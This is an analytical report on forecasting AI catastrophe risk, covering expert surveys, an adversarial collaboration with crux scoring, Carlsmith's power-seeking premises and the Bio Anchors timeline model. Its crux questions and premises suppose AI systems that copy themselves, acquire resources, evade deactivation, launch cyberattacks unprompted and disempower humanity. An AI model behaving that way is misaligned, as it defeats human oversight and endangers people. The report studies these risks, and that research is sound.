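In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. If these were the only two possibilities, the overall figure of 0.3% would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, since 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% ≈ 0.3%. This estimate is rough, because progress could also be moderate and medians don't generally combine as weighted averages. But it suggests that disagreement about the speed of progress could explain much of any disagreement about the total risk.

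Experts' short-run estimates of AI risk do not seem to have risen, even though AI has progressed faster over the past four years than most forecasters expected. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk by 2030 at 0.35%, though this compares different groups of experts.

### The MIT Delphi study

In the **Delphi method**, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to sway everyone else. The repeated rounds let people correct answers that came from misreading a question.

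The research group MIT FutureTech ran a three-round Delphi study with colleagues in Australia between September and November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

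The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%. They estimated that practical, cost-effective safeguards would lower this to 12%, and that four other risks would also stay above 10%.

These percentages can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the same event could belong to several categories. If they were independent, 18 risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way.

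Their definition of a catastrophe is also much broader than LEAP's. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy and privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top result as a roughly 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do "mass harm that could kill millions". Its opening summary didn't mention the financial threshold.

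That threshold may be fairly easy to reach. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, which would total over $100 billion in five years even without growth. AI is responsible for only part of that, and the experts may have had a single event in mind. But an expert who added up five years of AI-enabled fraud could reach "catastrophic" from financial losses alone.

The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. The researchers approached 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own subjects, and that the participants had no track record as forecasters.

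### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveys a wider population. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whether or not they work on risk. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed answers from 1,580.

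The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18.3%. About a year earlier, in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median can double even when few people change their minds. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are neighbouring choices, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of researchers who say 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

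Only about 10% of the people invited replied. Discussing the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Under that assumption, if *t* is the true share among everyone invited, then 3*t* ÷ (3*t* + 1 − *t*) = 0.51, so *t* is about 26%. The true median would then be below 10%, but about a quarter of researchers would still give a probability of at least 10%.

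The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so it probably includes too few of them.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

| Study | Harm in question | Date | Sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, catastrophe | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | May–June 2026 | Experts from a panel of over 300 | Median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
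| LEAP, major harm | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | May–June 2026 | Same panel | Median 62% by 2050 |
| MIT Delphi study | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm of other kinds | September–November 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | Mean of at least 10% by 2030 for each of 18 risks |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Median 10%, mean 18.3%, no end date |

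The two LEAP questions show how the same experts' estimates change with the definition. The panel gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which together imply about a 15% chance by 2031. Over roughly the same years, their estimate rises from 0.3% to about 15% when the threshold falls from 800 million deaths to 50 deaths or $100 billion.

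The MIT threshold lies between these two. An AI-driven event that kills a million people or costs over $100 billion would also count as a major harm event for LEAP. If LEAP's experts are consistent, they must give such an event a probability between 0.3% and about 15%. The difference in definitions could account for the whole gap between 0.3% and 10%, though nobody has asked the panel about the MIT threshold.

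The MIT study's highest figure, 21.5%, is above the panel's 15%, even though the panel's threshold was easier to meet. Differences in how the two define harm by deaths and money therefore can't fully explain the gap. The MIT figure may be higher because it includes harms such as the collapse of democracy, which LEAP's question left out. It may also be higher because the study used means, which a few very high answers can raise, or because its experts were more worried.

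The 10% in the AI Impacts survey differs from LEAP's 0.3% mainly because of the date. LEAP's experts give 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100 for the same outcome, a 17-fold increase, which leaves only a factor of two between the surveys. AI Impacts sets no end date and includes disempowerment, which could happen with few deaths, and both should make its figure higher. But it also asks about extinction, which is much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, the outcome in LEAP's question. The two groups of experts may therefore disagree more than their figures suggest, or hardly at all.

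### Effects of wording

The AI Impacts surveys ask some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and ask others the same about every occupation. Researchers give much later dates for occupations, which is inconsistent because occupations are made up of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level within 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. In the latest survey, the corresponding dates were 2042 and 2098. After four surveys over eight years, the team that runs them still doesn't fully understand the gap.

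The risk questions have a similar problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI causes it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the narrower question should have had the lower median. Mentioning a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

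People may not think of extinction unless someone asks about it. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with the 10% median, because someone can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about things that are already happening.

Answers to a clearly worded question can still be misreported. In 2025 LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose each description in December 2030 as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and readers including titotal objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

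In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That expected share can differ from the probability an expert assigns to rapid progress. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the entire panel will recognise it, and expects no votes for "rapid" otherwise, should answer 23%, which is also her probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would also answer 23%, although he thinks rapid progress is impossible. The corrected figure therefore can't be used to confirm the 24% chance of rapid progress that the panel's risk estimates seem to imply.

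### Evidence about opinion and evidence about risk

These surveys are good evidence that serious concern about AI is common among people who work on it. With about 1,500 answers, random sampling error on the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Christiano's calculation suggests that even if there were a strong bias in who replied, a large minority of researchers would still give at least a 10% chance. The surveys also show that researchers disagree about policy despite this concern. When AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% preferred a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

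Expert surveys are weak evidence about the size of the risk from AI. Experts' answers are evidence about the risk only if they would have been different had the risk been different, and nobody has tested whether these experts can tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Surveying more experts doesn't solve this, because averaging can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

A government could therefore reasonably fund research into AI risk because half of the researchers who replied put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Multiplying 10% by eight billion lives and treating the product as a measured death toll would be much less reasonable. The panelists' written reasons may be more useful to the government than their numbers. For example, some of LEAP's experts think a smaller disaster would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity,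 and researchers can compare that claim with how governments have responded to earlier disasters.

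## Experiments in which forecasters weigh the arguments

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament hardly persuaded each other about AI, even though they worked in mixed teams and were offered bonuses for persuasive rationales. Some critics blamed the tournament rather than the arguments. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that after so long on LessWrong he had half forgotten that intelligent people could dismiss recent AI progress as hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. He also noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote afterwards that comments and messages became less frequent as the tournament went on. If these complaints were right, better-prepared people with more time might come to agree.

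### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an **adversarial collaboration**, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and the team later published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

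The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute paid everyone by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

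The sceptics began by reading the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions on which they might disagree. The participants forecast whether AI would cause an **existential catastrophe** by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

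| Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved five percentage points closer, almost entirely because the concerned group's fell, but little of this change was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

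Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, the sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list when asked for the sceptics' best arguments, and the sceptics did about as well at stating the concerned participants' arguments. However, a few people still thought the other side had missed their point, and people can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

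The groups also disagreed about catastrophes that some people might survive. The concerned group put the chance that AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, while the sceptics put it at 1%. Their estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

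| Median probability of one of these harms from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use such systems widely.

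Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 3023, so these figures only describe what the participants believe. They show the sceptics weren't complacent. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How to score a crux

A **crux** is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of an existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

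They scored each question by its **value of information**, or how much a person expects to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if they do, she will put the risk at 28%. If they don't, she must put it at (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7% to be consistent with her 20% estimate.

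The score uses the logarithmic penalty from the section on track records. If Alice believes that a catastrophe has probability *p* and says so, her expected penalty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Her expected penalty is 0.500 at 20%, 0.593 at 28% and 0.435 at 15.7%. Averaged over the two possible answers about self-copying, it is 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 = 0.490, which is 0.010 lower than before. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce the penalty by the full 0.500, so the self-copying question achieves about 2% of the largest possible reduction, a good score by the standards of this study.

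The answer to a question about an alarming event can leave a forecaster's estimate of AI risk unchanged. Eve, a sceptic (all the participants' names are aliases), thought there was a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, she put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened, so the question had no value of information for her.

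The **value of discrimination** measures how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. Blake, who was sceptical about AI risk, and Yael, who was concerned about it, considered whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The question named METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

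| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two chances in the top row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than now. The researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale instead, multiplying the difference between two probabilities by the difference between their log odds. On that scale, the expected disagreement falls by about 5%, from 1.135 to 1.074.

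Blake accounts for hardly any of this convergence. Yael's own forecasts imply no change on average, since 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. Her expected forecast falls only because the combined chance of a "yes" is lower than the chance she gave it. If the evaluators find these abilities, she and Blake will disagree more than they do today.

### The strongest cruxes

The question about evaluators was still the best that anyone found. Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gave 121 pairs, and for 49 of them one of the question's two versions was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question due by 2030. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs. For the typical pair, the evaluator question was expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

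| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
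| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

All these figures are group medians. The sceptics started at about 0.1% and the other group at about 25%. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if the evaluators found these abilities, but they thought such a finding very unlikely. To be consistent, they had to think it unlikely, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%.

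For each group, the most informative question due to be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would cut its estimate from 25% to 6% if respected safety researchers became less worried, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Learning the answer would widen the disagreement between Riley, who was concerned, and Claire, a sceptic, by about 10% on average.

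Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in both groups would learn nothing from whether American economic growth averages 4% a year, or whether the US government requires tests before companies release AI systems. Participants also disagreed about what a much bigger boom would mean. If the world economy grew by over 15% in some year before 2070, ten would think a catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close.

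The estimates for single questions are also unreliable. In two versions of a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in separate incidents, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the answer was "yes" was 37% when they had ten minutes and 17% when they had an hour. A "yes" would make them more worried than before if the first figure is right, and less worried if the second is.

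The institute will score most of the questions in 2030, and only a "yes" can come sooner. One question that might resolve early is whether a developer will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power. A single cyberattack that the system launches on its own would count. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%, so a "yes" would favour the concerned group's forecasts by 6 to 1. It would do much less to settle the argument about 2100, because the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

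A single question could resolve most of a large disagreement about AI risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute's report describes, though the Institute suggests this is unlikely. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such a transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove almost all their disagreement. The real participants found no question like this, which is decent evidence that their dispute isn't mainly about the next few years, though they may have failed to think of the right question.

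### Carlsmith's six premises

Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to break the argument into parts. Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Each of his premises assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
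| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than agents that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some agents in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

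Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, looked for new figures for the separate premises and found none, so readers can't tell which premise Carlsmith now thought more likely.

In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, asked superforecasters to rate the same premises. Their median for a catastrophe by 2070 was about 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's original total. Small disagreements about each premise can produce a gap this large. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's figures by about a quarter, so that 65% becomes 50% and 40% becomes 31%, brings his total down to 1%. Rejecting a single premise can produce the same gap, but it calls for a different reply.

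### Problems with multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose AI systems are either easy or hard to control, with a 50% chance of each. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe, and each has an 80% chance if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each has a 50% chance overall, so a careless forecaster multiplies the three 50% chances and gets 12.5%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%. The first failure is a sign that control is hard, which should raise the forecast for the next failure to 68% and for the one after that to 76%.

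A long list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people rarely give any stage a probability close to 100%, even when success at the earlier stages makes that stage nearly certain.

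The same trick works in the other direction. When Yael had to summarise the sceptics' case, she wrote that "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must all happen for it to occur, while for her own side she wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive". If humanity has to get six things right and has an 80% chance with each, it survives only 26% of the time. Neither list of conditions is neutral, and a careful forecaster could write out both and check whether the two resulting probabilities add up to 100%.

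There is some evidence that multiplying estimates for separate premises lowers the total only modestly, at least among people already interested in AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 such people on a slightly changed version of Carlsmith's premises that set no deadline and assumed that someone builds AI of about human ability. Their average estimates for the separate premises multiply to 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2%.

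A list of premises also covers only one route to disaster. Bates asked about AI systems that get out of control, so one of his premises was that nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task. The average answer was 62.5%, and the calculation leaves out the other 37.5%. Multiplying that 37.5% by the answers for the two earlier premises puts about 27% of the probability (0.972 × 0.728 × 0.375) in futures where someone does give AI such a task. Leaving out these futures is fine for estimating the risk from accidents but not the total risk. The omission may matter less for extinction than for smaller disasters. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration put extinction through deliberate human misuse by 2100 at 0.5%, compared with 12% for an AI system causing it intentionally.

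Bates mainly argued that averages hide how uncertain people are about each premise. He borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to estimate how likely it is that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picked a random survey answer for each premise, multiplied the answers to get a total risk, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the totals were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The geometric mean of all the totals was 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate of the risk.

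The argument is right that the totals are low because a high figure for one premise can't offset a very low figure for another. Four premises at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% doesn't raise the total.

But 1.6% is the wrong number for someone who has to act. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 37.3%. The geometric mean of the two is 1.9%, but about 187 in 1,000 such situations would end in catastrophe, so anyone who bet at 1.9% would lose badly. The ordinary average, 18.7%, gives the right odds. The ordinary average is also the right one to use for the simulation. Because the computer picked each answer independently, the average of its totals has to be close to the product of the average answers, which is 18.7%.

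A geometric mean makes more sense as a way of combining opinions, like the averaging of log odds in the section on surveys. Even with a geometric mean, the simulation mixes one person's answer to one premise with another person's answer to the next, so it may produce combinations that nobody believes. For example, it can combine one person's view that AI is hard to align with another's view that it is easy to contain, although someone who thinks AI is hard to align probably also thinks it is hard to contain.

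Bates's more useful conclusion is that research into whether the risk is low or high would be very valuable if about half of the plausible values are below 3% and a few are above 50%. He thinks the most informative premise to study is whether an AI system that starts to seek power could go on to disempower humanity. His respondents were split on this premise, giving it an average probability of 57%, or 76% among those who called themselves experts.

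### Why so few people changed their minds

The stalemate is some evidence that the case for catastrophe is weak, as the sceptics' supporters argue, because nine people with excellent records heard it from its own advocates, could repeat it accurately, and still weren't convinced. But the institute chose the sceptics from people who had already spent months in the tournament and stayed below 1%, so it had selected people whom these arguments don't persuade. The concerned participants weren't convinced by the sceptics' arguments either, and nobody takes that as proof that the sceptics' arguments are weak.

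Different starting points may explain more of the disagreement. To move from 0.1% to 20%, a sceptic would have to multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 250. An argument that doubled the odds would be impressive by most standards, but it would take the sceptic only to 0.2%. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree once they know each other's conclusions and trust each other's rationality. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and here it was false. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after people arrived.

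Each group also gave most weight to its own experts. The institute thinks they did this more for information than out of loyalty, because if people you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something surprising. This is reasonable for each person, but it leaves the two groups with almost no shared source of evidence.

The sceptics may also have had no training in forecasting probabilities this small. Their final estimates ran from one in a million to one in 50, a 20,000-fold spread within one group. As the section on track records showed, it takes over a thousand resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly gives events a 1% chance from one who gives them 0.1%. Claire's first estimate was one in a billion, which is hard to defend given the chance that her reasoning contains a mistake.

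CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* goes further and questions whether a single probability is the right way to express this kind of ignorance. Its example is a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and a single figure would leave out that uncertainty. Many forecasters of AI risk would be more honest to give a range, though a government would still have to decide how much to spend.

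Some people who work in forecasting think forecasters explain their reasoning in too little detail for opponents to learn much from it. Tournaments ask dozens of questions, so the best way to win is to get roughly the right answer to all of them instead of studying one in depth. The published result is a good forecast with many comments of mixed quality. The adversarial collaboration partly shared this problem, since participants made most of their crux forecasts in ten minutes and gave only brief reasons. People who hold this view want forecasters to publish their sources and a model whose numbers others can change.

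Others reply that numbers are useful on their own for things like weather and elections, and that even forecasts without explanations show where people disagree and when opinion shifts. Many good forecasters also already build models as part of their work. The Good Judgment study is some evidence against the complaint too, because Carlsmith had given those superforecasters the kind of model the critics want, and their risk estimates still ended up far below his. This evidence isn't decisive, since the superforecasters apparently built no models of their own for him to examine.

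Stalemates are less common when opponents can collect new data together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scientists who had worked with their rivals. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each theory holds. Unlike the forecasters, who had each other's arguments and a list of questions about 2030, these scientists could run experiments.

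## Quantitative models of AI progress and harm

A quantitative model lets people who disagree about AI argue over specific assumptions. Suppose a forecaster uses chip prices, spending and a few other inputs to estimate a 50% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2050. A critic can replace the input that looks wrong and see how much the estimate changes, which isn't possible if the forecaster gives only the final probability. Researchers can also measure some inputs within a year or two, long before they can check the forecast itself.

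A model may also be more accurate than its builder's intuition. *Updating my AI timelines* describes a forecaster's model that predicted human-level language models by 2030. The forecaster had put more trust in an impression that a certain kind of problem would hold these systems back, but after using them concluded that the model had perhaps deserved more trust. However, the builder chooses the inputs and how to combine them, and with enough choices a model can produce almost any answer. It therefore matters whether anyone has compared the model's predictions with later events.

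### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report now known as Bio Anchors. She asked when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

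Cotra first estimated how many FLOP a transformative model would need using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She counted this in six ways, which Epoch AI summarises.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
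| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with a brain's processing power that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Like the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
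| Long horizon | Like the short horizon, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This is clear at once for a system that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra thought the horizon was the largest uncertainty in the model, and it moves the estimate by a factor of 100,000.

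The second step was to estimate how much computation developers could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms, she assumed, would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

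The third step was to find when the two amounts meet. A simplified version needs only one line of arithmetic. Each year, spending multiplies the available computation by 1.41 and cheaper chips multiply it by 1.32, while better algorithms make it go 1.3 times as far. Together that is a factor of about 2.43 a year. The medium-horizon estimate is 3 × 10¹¹ times what GPT-3 used, so the wait from 2020 is

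log₁₀(3 × 10¹¹) ÷ log₁₀(2.43) = 11.5 ÷ 0.385 ≈ 30 years,

which gives 2050. This leaves out the burst of spending before 2025, which would bring the date forward, and the ceilings on later growth, which would push it back. Cotra's full model used a wide range of values for each anchor. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

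Cotra released the model as computer code and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". One reader compared her model to a climate model. Someone who thinks a shortage of data will hold AI back, for instance, can enter that belief as a higher requirement and still use the rest of the model.

People who changed the inputs got very different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the AI 2027 project, remembers putting in the values he believed and getting a median of about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced Cotra's figures for prices, spending and algorithms with ones based on the superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament, and got a median of about 2090. It kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation a transformative model needs, because the superforecasters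 hadn't forecast that.

A model that gives 2030, 2050 or 2090 depending on who chooses the inputs can't establish which year is right. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method, but thought it could still put rough bounds on the plausible dates.

### Why Cotra's date now looks too late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) finds that Cotra's main premises held up. AI has improved since 2020 largely because companies built enormous data centres, and better algorithms have acted much like extra computation. But most people who follow the subject no longer find a median in the 2050s plausible, and their estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

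The post attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 suggest 200%, meaning that each year developers could reach the same result with a third of the computation needed the year before.

Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of how much computation image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one, which they can't do with a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task,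 on which researchers had already made many of the possible gains.

The simplified calculation shows how much each input matters.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Date for the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4-fold | 2050 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in the AlexNet study | 3.1-fold | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| Physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
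| Both of the last two changes | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Algorithms make the biggest difference, but physical computation makes almost as much. Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's figures for spending and prices close to right. The table is a little unfair to her because it omits the quick rise in spending she expected before 2025, but her assumption that spending growth would then slow also made her forecast date later.

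Faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important. At Cotra's rate, the lifetime estimate gives 2033 and the evolution estimate 2067, but growth of 10.7-fold a year moves these dates to 2025 and 2037. At the faster rate, developers would already have passed the lifetime estimate without producing transformative AI, which is evidence that it was too low. The other anchors remain largely untested because nobody yet knows how much computation a transformative model needs. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's median with what informed people expect today, but those expectations could also be wrong.

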